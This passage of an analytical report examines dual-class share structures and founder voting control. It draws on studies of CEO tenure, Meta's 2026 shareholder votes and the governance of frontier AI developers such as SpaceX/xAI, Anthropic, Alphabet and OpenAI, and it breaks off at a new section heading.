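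The three-year period also falls within the years when Cremers and colleagues found a premium. Ritter's figures are therefore good evidence that buyers of dual-class technology stocks have done well early on. They don't show how investors fare when a founder is still in control 15 years later.

### Do chief executives stay longer?

Adams and Ferreira studied American companies that went public between 2000 and 2025 and found no sign that chief executives last longer at those with dual-class shares. Longer tenures would be expected if unequal votes protected bad managers. The chief executive who took the company public could expect to serve 6.24 of the first ten years after listing at a dual-class company and 6.53 at a single-class one, a difference that is not statistically significant. Among founders who were chief executives, the difference was only seven weeks.

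These estimates include executives who are still in office, which matters because so many dual-class companies listed recently. The method was also precise enough to detect other differences, such as founders serving 1.12 years longer than other chief executives. Long tenure therefore seems to go with being a founder more than with having extra votes.

Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) reached a similar result by comparing 79 dual-class companies with comparable single-class ones. The median chief executive lasted 5.6 years after the IPO at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the single-class ones. Acquisitions accounted for the whole gap, because the researchers counted each sale as the end of the chief executive's tenure, and buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies but only 16% of the dual-class ones. Chief executives were dismissed or resigned without a sale at about the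 same rate in both groups, between 7% and 8% a year. Poor performance was also about equally likely to be the reason for a departure in both groups.

Protection from takeovers is one of the main benefits a founder gets from extra votes. Adams and Ferreira treat an acquired company as leaving their data, not as a chief executive losing the job, so their estimates largely omit this protection. Their finding is good evidence that dual-class companies, while they remain independent, replace their chief executives about as often as other companies do, but it is weaker evidence that founders with extra votes are as easy to remove as other chief executives.

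Stock prices suggest that some founders may stay too long. Aran and colleagues found that shares of dual-class companies rose when a chief executive left without a sale, while those of single-class companies barely moved or fell. Very long tenures are too rare to study properly. Adams and Ferreira could confirm only 21 founders who were still chief executives 11 years after a dual-class IPO. Founders can also give up the job but keep control, as Google's did in 2019.

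## Does founder control change how a company treats the public?

Founder control lets one or two people make decisions that affect the public, but there is little good evidence that they decide worse than other shareholders would. When a company profits by harming outsiders, the founder and the other shareholders all gain, so shifting votes away from the founder often doesn't change how the company behaves. At Meta, outside shareholders vote overwhelmingly for more power but reject most proposals about harm to users. Founder control matters more when the founder has personal goals, which can help or harm the public.

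### Why more votes for shareholders need not help anyone else

The usual argument against dual-class shares is that they can harm other shareholders. Harm to people outside the company is called a social cost, or negative externality. The textbook example is a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. Unless the law intervenes, the owners can ignore this harm because it doesn't affect their own revenue or expenses.

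Suppose a new feature on a social network would earn the company $1 billion and do $3 billion of harm to its users. Under one share, one vote, the shareholders would approve it because they would gain $1 billion between them. A controlling founder with 13.5% of the equity, about Mark Zuckerberg's stake in Meta, would also approve it because he would gain $135 million.

The two sides disagree only if the founder has some personal reason to. Let *P* be the company's profit from a decision, *f* the founder's economic interest, and *b* what the decision is worth to the founder personally, with a bad conscience or a damaged reputation counting as negative. Outside shareholders who care only about money want the feature if *P* > 0. The founder wants it if

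*fP* + *b* > 0

If the founder would pay $200 million to avoid being responsible for the harm, *b* is −$200 million. A founder with 13.5% of the equity then rejects the feature, and the other shareholders lose $865 million that they would have voted to take. A founder who owned the whole company would accept the feature, because refusing would cost the full $1 billion. A small stake lowers the cost to a founder of acting on good intentions, just as it lowers the cost of taking private benefits of control, because other shareholders bear most of the loss in both cases.

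A controlling founder also bears only part of the cost of pursuing harmful aims, which can weaken the law's deterrent effect. Suppose a harmful project earns the company nothing but is worth $200 million to the founder, perhaps because it spreads political views the founder cares about. Outside shareholders would drop the project if they expected any fine. A founder with 13.5% of the equity would continue unless the expected fine exceeded about $1.5 billion.

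Shareholders also have motives other than profit from the company. Some are parents of its users, and a large pension fund owns shares in other companies that may bear part of the harm the company causes. But these motives affect a vote only if shareholders care enough to give up some of that profit.

### Shill's argument about political power

In *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock* (2023), Shill, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argues that dual-class stock can turn a company's political power into one person's power. Shill starts from the founders' argument that unequal votes protect an unusual vision and so help a company become very large. Unequal votes also remove checks, such as board elections and takeovers, that sometimes restrain bad behaviour.

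American companies share many of the constitutional rights of individuals. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the government may not limit a company's independent spending on political speech. In *Hobby Lobby* (2014), it let a family-owned chain of shops refuse, on religious grounds, to provide contraceptive coverage that the law required. The court noted that the chain had few owners but did not expressly limit its ruling to such companies.

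Corporate law also protects a company's donations and political spending, because judges rarely question them under the business judgment rule. In *Kahn v. Sullivan*, a Delaware case, a company helped pay for a museum to house an art collection that its chief executive partly owned. The courts concluded that the rule would probably protect the gift.

Shill argues that whoever elects the board can use the company's money and legal rights for their own ends. He divides the resulting social costs into "frolics" and "exploits."

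A frolic is an action that has little to do with the company's business, such as a large donation to the founder's old school. Shill imagines a company called Snap Lobby, with Snap's share structure and Hobby Lobby's religious mission. By 2023, Snap's two founders held more than 99% of the votes with about 9% of the equity. If founders with that much control claimed a religious exemption from providing contraceptive coverage, they could say that no significant voting shareholder disagreed. Shill thinks courts would take the claim seriously but does not predict the result.

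In an exploit, the founder uses the company's size to help the business at the public's expense, for example by funding politicians who oppose antitrust enforcement. Shareholders profit from this, so giving them more votes is unlikely to stop it. Shill's real-world example is Google, which raised its lobbying spending by 27% in 2021 as political pressure on large technology companies grew.

The argument about frolics is sound, because in these cases *b* is large and outside shareholders have no reason to agree. Its practical importance is less clear, because a founder can also spend a personal fortune on politics. Zuckerberg's Meta shares were worth about $226 billion at the end of 2025. But the company gives a founder things that are harder to buy, such as control over what billions of people see and a staff of lobbyists who already know the regulators.

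The argument about exploits is weaker. Shill acknowledges that Apple, Exxon Mobil and General Motors, which do not have dual-class shares, also try to influence politics. He answers that dual-class companies have more power to abuse because their share structure helped them grow. But he assumes this benefit without taking a position on whether it is real. If unequal votes don't make companies larger, as the sales figures of Cremers and colleagues suggest, an exploit at Google is much the same problem as lobbying at Apple.

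Under Shill's proposal, the SEC would address frolics by making it easier for shareholders to put proposals to a vote at dual-class companies. It would address exploits by barring these companies from government contracts for two years after a political contribution. The contract ban is better because it makes the conduct more expensive for everyone who would otherwise profit from it. Easier access to the ballot would publicize a dispute, but the founder could still win every vote.

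Shill doesn't claim that dual-class shares do society more harm than good. If founder control helps good companies grow, the public gains from new medicines, software and tax revenue that investors cannot keep for themselves.

### Harm without a controlling shareholder

Boeing has one vote per share and no controlling shareholder. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the US aviation regulator about software involved in both crashes.

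Boeing's shareholders had the formal powers that Meta's shareholders lack, but they couldn't use them against a danger they didn't know about. Those powers were more useful after the 737 MAX crashes. The board that shareholders elect dismissed the chief executive in December 2019, nine months after the second crash, whereas nobody can dismiss a founder who controls the board. The crashes also cost shareholders heavily, so Boeing is more an example of failed oversight than of a company profiting from harm to the public.

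Twitter is a closer comparison for Meta. Until Elon Musk bought it in 2022, it was a widely held company with one vote per share. Earlier that year, it paid $150 million to settle a government complaint that it had asked users for phone numbers to secure their accounts and then used the numbers to target advertising. The Federal Trade Commission had made the same accusation against Facebook in 2019, as part of a much larger privacy case. Both companies got most of their revenue from advertising, so both could profit from using the numbers this way, regardless of who controlled the votes.

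These cases show that companies can cause serious harm without founder control. Founder control might still make harm more frequent, since a founder who cannot be removed could ignore warnings for longer.

### Founders who accept a cost

In 1916 Henry Ford was planning a huge factory on the River Rouge and cutting the price of his cars even though he could sell all he made. He said he wanted to employ more people and spread the benefits of the industry. Minority shareholders, led by the Dodge brothers, sued to have the money paid out as dividends. In 1919 Michigan's supreme court let Ford build the factory but ordered the company to pay a large dividend.

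Outside shareholders might well have refused Ford's plans, which stood to benefit car buyers and workers. But the factory was also a good investment, and lower dividends left the Dodge brothers with less money for their competing car company. Ford owned most of the stock, so he bore most of the cost himself. Shill points out that he could now have the same freedom with far less of the equity.

Newspapers are a clearer example of the public benefit. The families behind the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* all used unequal votes, and some commentators whom Shill cites argue that the purpose was to allow decisions for non-economic reasons. A family that values its paper's reputation has reason to support an expensive investigation that upsets advertisers, while an investor who cares only about profit has little. But the share structure doesn't ensure that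 the family's heirs will value the paper's reputation too.

### What statistics could show

Shill observed in 2023 that research on dual-class shares focused on investors and largely ignored the rest of society. He also doubts that anyone can show that unequal votes cause social benefits, because companies choose their own structures. Adams and Ferreira do not try to identify the effect of dual-class shares on company behaviour in their 2026 data. They do find that the boards of dual-class companies have more founders but otherwise look much like other boards. If founders treat the public differently, the usual measures of board structure probably won't show it.

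The selection problem is especially bad for counts of legal violations, because dual-class companies are larger on average and regulators may watch large companies more closely. Suppose regulators penalize 20% of large companies and 5% of small ones each year, regardless of how votes are divided. If 60% of dual-class companies are large, compared with 20% of single-class ones, then 14% of dual-class companies and 8% of single-class ones will receive a penalty. Unequal votes would appear to raise the penalty rate by 75% even though they had no effect.

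Comparisons of innovation have a similar flaw. Technology companies do more research and are also more likely to have dual-class shares, so a higher average number of patents among dual-class companies would be weak evidence that founder control increases innovation. Environmental and social ratings depend heavily on a company's industry. Differences in the quality of financial reports could reflect companies' ages, because young companies have less experience of public reporting.

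Shill's doubt goes too far, however. Researchers could follow companies that switched share structures, as Kim and Michaely did to study company value, and track their patents, fines, pollution or corrected accounts. The main obstacle is that most switches to unequal votes predate the exchanges' ban on them, so the best natural comparisons are old. Companies still switch to equal votes, for instance when a sunset provision takes effect, but a company about to lose its founder may change its behaviour for other reasons.

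### Meta: what outside shareholders want

Meta's proxy statement (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had 60.8% of the votes on 1 April 2026. Nearly all of them came from 341.8 million shares with ten votes each, which made up 13.5% of the company's stock. The wedge, or gap between his share of the votes and his share of the stock, was therefore about 47 percentage points. He could sell roughly 110 million of these shares, almost a third, and still have a majority of the votes.

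Each year a group of shareholders asks Meta to move to one vote per share. In 2026 they asked the board to take all practicable steps towards this and recommended phasing out the extra votes within seven years. Zuckerberg's share of the vote would fall to about 13.5%, still more than twice that of the largest institutional holder. The board replied that the present structure lets it focus on the long term, and that every director except Zuckerberg is independent. Those directors are independent under the exchange's definition, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect all of them.

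The proposal failed in May 2026, winning 26.5% of the votes cast for or against it. *Meta AGM Results*, by the newsletter writer corpgov, excludes Zuckerberg's votes and puts support among outside shareholders at 85.2%. This assumes that he voted all his shares against the proposal, which is almost certain because he had 3.4 billion votes and Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records only 1.3 billion in favour. The sponsors estimated outside support at 84% in 2024, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, and at 88% in 2025.

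The other proposals at the same meeting are more revealing:

| Proposal at Meta's 2026 meeting | Support among all votes | Support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish voting results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on the use of data for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Report on climate commitments | 6.9% | 22.3% |
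| Report on antisemitism and hate | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Assess the privacy effects of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on human rights | 4.2% | 13.6% |
| Report on linking executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Report on discrimination through the H-1B visa programme | 0.2% | 0.8% |

In 2026, Meta's outside shareholders voted by large majorities for all three proposals that would give them more power or more information about votes. They rejected all seven proposals about the company's effects on other people or the environment. Those seven would still have failed if Meta had had one vote per share.

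This is good evidence that equal voting would not by itself make Meta treat the public differently. It does not prove that investors are indifferent to harm, because most of these proposals asked only for a report, which a shareholder might consider useless or badly drafted. Investors might also press for changes in private if they could threaten to replace directors.

Other shareholders seem willing to vote against directors. Without Zuckerberg's votes, John Elkann would have had only 44.6% support, and Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee that handles pay and board nominations, 56.3%. Elkann had attended fewer than three-quarters of his meetings, which may explain his result.

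### Child safety

Outside shareholders used to be more supportive of child-safety proposals at Meta. A 2024 proposal asked the board to adopt targets and publish yearly figures on whether the company was reducing harm to children. PRI's *Child Safety Online at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* reports that it received 18.5% of all votes. The sponsors calculate that this was 59.1% of the votes outside management's control, up from 53.8% for a child-safety proposal in 2023. In both years, Zuckerberg's votes defeated a proposal that most other voting shareholders supported.

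Even if a majority had voted for it, the board could have refused the request. The targets could have been modest, and publishing figures does not require a company to improve them. But outsiders could have compared the figures from year to year, and at a company without a controlling shareholder, directors who ignored the vote would have risked losing their seats.

The 2026 proposal asked only for a study of whether Meta could link its executives' pay to child safety. Such a link would hardly have affected Zuckerberg, who receives a salary of $1, no bonus and no new stock. Most of his reported $25.1 million in compensation paid for security and private flights. The other four top executives received bonuses of $2.3 million to $2.8 million for 2025 and stock awards of $16.7 million to $18.4 million, so even linking their entire bonuses to child safety would have affected only a small part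 of their pay.

The weak proposal may explain much of the fall in support from 59% to 11%. Investors may also have become less interested in such campaigns. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, reports in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that the number of social proposals at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta fell between 2024 and 2026, as it did across the market.

### Which of Meta's decisions came from Zuckerberg's control?

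Open MIC's *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026), a brief from a group that campaigns through shareholders, asserts that shielding social media founders from investors contributed to real-world harm. Showing this for a particular decision requires evidence that the founder was responsible for it and that a board answerable to other shareholders would have decided differently. There is evidence of both in few of the disputes at Meta.

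Meta's spending on AI comes closest to showing that founder control changes a company's behavior. The sponsors of the equal-voting proposal say that Meta lost $214 billion of market value in October 2025 because this spending alarmed investors. Shareholders who wanted Meta to spend less had no way to force Zuckerberg to cut back. But Microsoft, which has no controlling shareholder, was also spending enormous sums on AI, so Meta might have done the same under a different board. If the spending was a mistake, it hurt shareholders most directly.

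Zuckerberg personally announced Meta's retreat from content moderation in January 2025, which included ending its work with outside fact-checkers in the United States. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, said the company had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure." His responsibility therefore seems fairly clear, but it is much less clear whether his voting control mattered. A hired chief executive could have made the same choice to please a new government or save money, and outside shareholders showed little enthusiasm for the proposals on hate and human rights the following year.

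The privacy cases are harder to trace to Zuckerberg's control, because using personal data for advertising made money for all shareholders. In November 2025 Meta's directors agreed to a $190 million settlement of a suit in which shareholders alleged that the board had failed to oversee him and Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer. The case ended without a ruling on whether directors who owe their seats to one man supervise him less strictly, though that is plausible. Boeing had no controlling shareholder, and its directors settled a similar suit over the 737 MAX for $237.5 million.

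More than 1,800 lawsuits, including claims by 42 state attorneys general, allege that Meta knew it was worsening young people's mental health and that adult strangers were contacting minors. Zuckerberg blocked a demand for better reporting on child safety in the 2023 and 2024 votes, but Meta might not have changed its products even if the demand had passed. Snap and Google also have founder control and face similar lawsuits, so Meta's closest competitors offer no comparison with a widely held company.

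Governments can change what is profitable for Meta without changing who votes. The European Union could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide revenue if preliminary findings against it are confirmed. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) estimates that fine at up to $12 billion. Zuckerberg's 13.5% share of a $12 billion loss would be about $1.6 billion. Australia has gone further. Since December 2025 it has banned social media accounts for children under 16, and Meta must comply whether or not its founder or other shareholders agree.

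## Who holds the votes at the frontier AI developers?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. At three of the five leading American developers, founders hold most of the votes: Elon Musk at SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together at Alphabet. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold just over half of the votes on most matters, but a trust chooses the majority of its board. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints every director. None of these arrangements ends on a fixed date.

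### SpaceX and its Class B shares

SpaceX became a frontier AI developer on 2 February 2026, when it acquired xAI, which develops the Grok models. xAI had bought the company behind X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) accounts for both deals as transactions under common control, because Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time. Through his votes at SpaceX, Musk now decides who runs its rocket, satellite, social network and AI businesses.

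SpaceX's public investors hold Class A shares with one vote each, while Musk and a few other insiders hold Class B shares with ten votes each. SpaceX may issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. Its charter authorizes 10 billion non-voting Class C shares, which the company could use to pay employees without reducing Musk's percentage of the votes.

Class B holders vote with everyone else and also have a separate right to elect 51% of the directors. Wang reported for Reuters in April 2026 that the board has nine members, so this right covers five seats. Musk fills those five because he owns most of Class B, and the other four because he has most of the combined vote. Only Class B holders can remove Musk, so in practice nobody can dismiss him without his consent.

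The separate right adds little to Musk's power today, but it would matter a great deal if he sold most of his stock. In May, he held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of the votes (investingLive, 2026). These figures imply that Class B made up about 46% of all shares, and the other insiders' Class B shares about 3%.

Class B shares become Class A shares when their holder sells them to an outsider. If Musk sold his Class A shares first and then his Class B shares, while the other insiders kept theirs, he would lose his majority of the combined vote when his stake fell to about 11.5% of the company. But he would still own more than half of Class B, and so fill five of the nine board seats, until his stake fell to about 3%. Between those two points, outside shareholders could win the other four seats but could not take over the board or remove him.

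SpaceX's super-voting shares have no time limit. The company also requires shareholders to take their disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge or jury. The SEC made this easier in September 2025, when it announced that such clauses would no longer affect whether it lets an IPO go ahead. Arbitrators' decisions are often confidential and do not bind later cases, so one investor's success does less to help the next. This is a serious loss for shareholders who cannot win a vote, particularly as Texas law already lets SpaceX bar derivative suits by all but the largest holders.

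### How many votes does Musk have?

Reports of Musk's voting power range from 79% to 88%. The best figure is 82.3%, as of the completion of the IPO. In its June amendment, SpaceX calculated that he would hold 82.4% if it sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, or 82.3% if the underwriters, the banks that handled the sale, also used their option to buy another 83,333,333 shares. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) confirmed the price and number of shares, and SpaceX later announced that the underwriters had used the whole option.

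The lowest figure predates the final prospectus. In April, The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported that Musk had about 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity. The May prospectus put his share of the votes before the IPO at 85.1%. The new shares sold to the public carried only one vote each, so they account for less than one point of the fall from 85.1% to 82.3%. SpaceX must also have issued or converted other stock, or counted it differently.

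The 88% figure probably comes from assuming that Musk's 42% of the equity is all in ten-vote Class B shares and that everyone else has one vote per share, which gives him 4.2 / (4.2 + 0.58) = 87.9% of the votes. This overstates his voting power, because other insiders also hold Class B shares and some of his own shares are Class A.

Musk's economic interest is less certain than his voting power. The May percentages for the two classes imply that he held about half of the outstanding shares, not 42%. The figures may differ because only some of them include stock that he can already vote but has not yet earned.

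### What investors asked SpaceX to change

In May 2026 CalPERS, which manages pensions for California's public employees, and two New York officials wrote to SpaceX about half a dozen of its planned governance rules. They relied on press reports because the prospectus was still confidential. They objected that Musk would have 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity. The prospectus SpaceX published on 20 May contained every provision they had criticized, according to Fortune (2026).

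The Council of Institutional Investors wrote on 9 June, after the amended prospectus came out, arguing that the ten-vote shares and the separate right to elect directors reinforced each other and repeating its call for a time limit. SpaceX priced its IPO two days later without making either change.

The objections did not stop SpaceX's share sale, which raised $75 billion before the underwriters used their option. It is harder to tell whether the objections lowered the price.

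### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic has separated economic ownership from votes more completely than SpaceX. Its public investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $94 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). Those shares carry one vote each, but together they can never have more than 49.9% of the general vote, however many Anthropic issues.

The other classes, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes on its cover, mostly carry either money or power:

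| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and other investors | One per share, sharing 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
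| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Shareholders decide most matters by the general vote, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Zinner confirms from the final prospectus that the 50.1% and the trust's board majority were unchanged at the IPO.

Anthropic's largest business partners hold Class N shares, which do not carry a general vote. After the IPO, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, before slight dilution from the underwriters' extra shares. Class N shares generally become Class A voting shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a buyer could vote shares that Amazon could not. Suppliers have some influence through contracts, which govern matters such as when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses rent. Zinner notes that having these contractual rights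 doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

Anthropic created the founders' share shortly before listing. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the share. The exchanges' Voting Rights Rule would almost certainly have prevented the company from adding it after the IPO.

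*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) lists the seven members of Founder LLC, the founders' company: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no say over the Class F vote.

Each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. At that ratio, the founders together own roughly a tenth of the company. Their Class A shares add about seven percentage points to the 50.1%.

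Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company between them. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can keep a say over the Class F share even after giving away 98% of their equity. If all seven gave away that much, they would together own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still have 50.1% of the general vote. With ten-vote shares, they would need to own 9.1% of the company to have the same share of the vote.

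### Electing a director

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust fills four, one of which also requires additional approval, and the general vote fills the other three.

In a vote for one of the three general seats, Founder LLC casts its whole 50.1% the way a majority of its seven founders chooses. Any four founders can therefore elect a nominee, even if every other Class A holder votes against.

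If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the deadlock rule splits the Class F votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a nominee, three oppose and one abstains, while Class A holders vote 60% to 40% against. The Class F votes then also split 60% to 40% against, and the nominee loses by that margin. A deadlock would thus leave the decision to the Class A holders, including the founders, who own roughly 15% of that class.

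Ordinary shareholders do not vote on the other four seats. The trustees choose those directors and can remove them. The trust has five positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and a majority of them appoints new trustees without a shareholder vote.

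The trustees must give the board's nominating and governance committee advance notice of a new trustee's appointment. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, can sit on that committee because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The founders therefore learn of the appointment beforehand, but notice alone gives them no veto.

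A majority of the board can dismiss the chief executive, so the four directors the trust chooses could dismiss Dario Amodei even if all seven founders objected. They could not remove him from the board if he held a general seat, because the founders' votes would keep him there. Before the IPO, he and Daniela Amodei held the two seats that common shareholders filled.

The trust's majority also depends on its seats being full. In early October one of the four was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three trust directors and three others, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie, which would have been especially awkward in a dispute over his own job.

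### Approving a merger

Delaware law normally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger. If another company offered to buy Anthropic, the directors would consider the offer first. The four directors chosen by the trust could reject it by themselves, and the shareholders would then not vote on it.

If the board approves the offer, it goes to the general vote. Four founders can now defeat it by committing the Class F share, even if every Class A holder outside their group wants to sell. They can also approve it if all those holders object. Amazon and Google together hold 28% of the equity but normally have no vote.

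The founders and the trust can therefore each block a merger, but neither can complete one alone. If the founders are deadlocked, the Class F votes again follow the Class A votes, which gives public investors real influence over the merger.

A hostile bidder could not get around Anthropic's board by buying stock. Even with every Class A and Class N share, it would have only 49.9% of the general vote, so it could not elect a single director. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, Delaware law also requires its directors to consider more than the price of a bid. They must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the company's stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

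### Can anyone overrule the trust?

Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy and exercise influence mainly by choosing directors (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). A trustee who disagreed with the release of a new model could advise against it or help replace directors, but could not stop it directly.

The trust's power may also be less secure than its four seats suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Class E would give employees the votes to do this, although they have no say in ordinary elections. In the earlier charter, loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust without its consent, but presumed that the private trust agreement contained one.

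If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is a strong check on the founders only when employees support it or stay neutral. Employees who believed the founders were taking dangerous risks could withhold their votes and leave the trust in place. But most employees own stock and work for the founders, so they have reasons to side with the founders in an ordinary dispute over how fast to grow.

### What happens when the founders leave

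The Class F share ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. This event-based sunset comes late. When only three founders remain, any two form a majority and can cast 50.1% of the general vote. If those two had each given away 80% of their shares, they would together own about 0.6% of the company.

After Class F ends, Class A holders will have the whole general vote. But Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups of similar size, and one group will stand for election each year for a three-year term. Companies once commonly used such staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers. If the trust's right to choose directors had also ended, a bidder who won every vote would still need two annual elections to replace a majority of the seven directors.

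The trust's Class T share has no end date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but sees it as a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The present trustees' backgrounds fit that description fairly well, since they are distinguished in health, security, economics and physics, but none is known mainly for AI safety research. That may matter less while the founders, several of whom are AI researchers, remain.

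### Alphabet

Alphabet, which owns the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has a more conventional structure. Its Class A shares carry one vote, its Class B shares ten and its Class C shares none. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of Class B, which gives them a little over half of the votes with roughly a tenth of the equity. Neither has a majority alone, so they control the company only when they vote together.

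Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up their executive posts at Alphabet in 2019 but remain on the board. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has no controlling stake. The board can dismiss him, and Page and Brin together can replace the board. Class B shares generally convert to Class A when sold, but the founders' votes have no time limit. Alphabet can pay employees and buy companies with non-voting Class C stock, so it can grow without reducing the founders' percentage of the votes.

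Founder control is common among AI developers but not universal. Microsoft and Amazon, which both train large models, have one vote per share and no majority shareholder.

### OpenAI and its foundation

Under a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation gained the right to appoint and remove all the directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs OpenAI's business. OpenAI's founders have no super-voting shares that control the company. After the restructuring, the foundation owned about 26% of the equity, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. New share sales dilute those stakes but not the foundation's right to choose the board.

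As a nonprofit, the foundation has no shareholders to elect its directors, so the board fills its own vacancies. When the restructuring took effect, nearly the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. A foundation that shares most of its directors with the company cannot supervise it as an outsider would. Anthropic's trust is more independent in that respect, because its trustees are a separate group from the company's directors.

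OpenAI's history also shows that the power to dismiss a chief executive can fail in practice if the staff will not stay. On 17 November 2023 its board, which then answered to no shareholders, used its undisputed legal right to dismiss Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts that employees revolted and investors applied huge pressure. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

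The same could happen to Anthropic's trust if it dismissed a founder whom employees supported. OpenAI's employees succeeded by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees may be able to use their Class E votes instead.

OpenAI could change its structure before it lists. It announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus but had not decided when to go public, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. OpenAI was still private in early December. A company that files confidentially must publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts marketing its shares to investors. Until OpenAI publishes its prospectus, outsiders cannot know whether it will give Altman or anyone else special voting stock.

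### Private laboratories and Chinese developers

Private companies disclose much less than public ones. Anyone can obtain a Delaware company's charter, but agreements among its shareholders, which can matter as much, usually stay secret. Former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab. Press reports in 2025 described founders' shares there with 100 votes each and a board on which Murati's vote outweighed all the others combined. If those terms are still in force, the board could not dismiss her even if investors held most of the seats. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, grew out of a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded. As of 2025, Liang controlled DeepSeek mainly by owning most of it, so he bore most of the financial losses from his own mistakes, unlike a founder with a small stake and extra votes.

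Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu listed with equal votes for every share. MiniMax has weighted voting rights, but under Chapter 8A of the exchange's listing rules, its founder, unlike Musk, has no extra votes when shareholders elect independent directors.

Among the larger Chinese technology groups listed in Hong Kong, Tencent has one vote per share. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, owns most of its ten-vote shares, and Alibaba's partners can still nominate most of its board. Hong Kong let Baidu and Alibaba keep these structures because they had listed in New York first.

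### The five American developers compared

The table sets out the position at the leading American developers as of December 2026.

| Developer | Controllers' economic interest | Votes | Who can remove the chief executive | Sunset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk: about 42% to 50%, depending on which shares count | Musk: 82.3% after the IPO | Only Class B holders, among whom Musk has a large majority | No time limit |
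| Anthropic | Co-founders: roughly 10%; trust: none | Founder LLC: 50.1% of the general vote; trust: elects four of seven directors | A majority of the board, most of which the trust chooses | Class F ends when fewer than three founders remain for 90 days; Class T has no end date |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin: roughly 10% | Page and Brin: just over 50% | The board, which Page and Brin can replace if they agree | No time limit |
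| Meta | Zuckerberg: 13.5% | Zuckerberg: 60.8% | The board, which Zuckerberg elects | No time limit |
| OpenAI | Foundation: about 26% in October 2025 | Foundation: appoints and removes all directors | The board | None for the foundation's rights |

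## Should the law cap founder control at frontier AI developers?

A legal cap would be most useful against a founder who used an AI company to gain personal power, because the other shareholders would have good reason to stop that. It would do much less to limit profitable risks, since the shareholders who gained votes would share the profit. At some developers it could also give votes to the cloud companies that supply the computing power. It is hard to judge from developers' conduct whether a cap would help, because outside shareholders control none of the five leading American developers.

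### Harm to people who never bought shares

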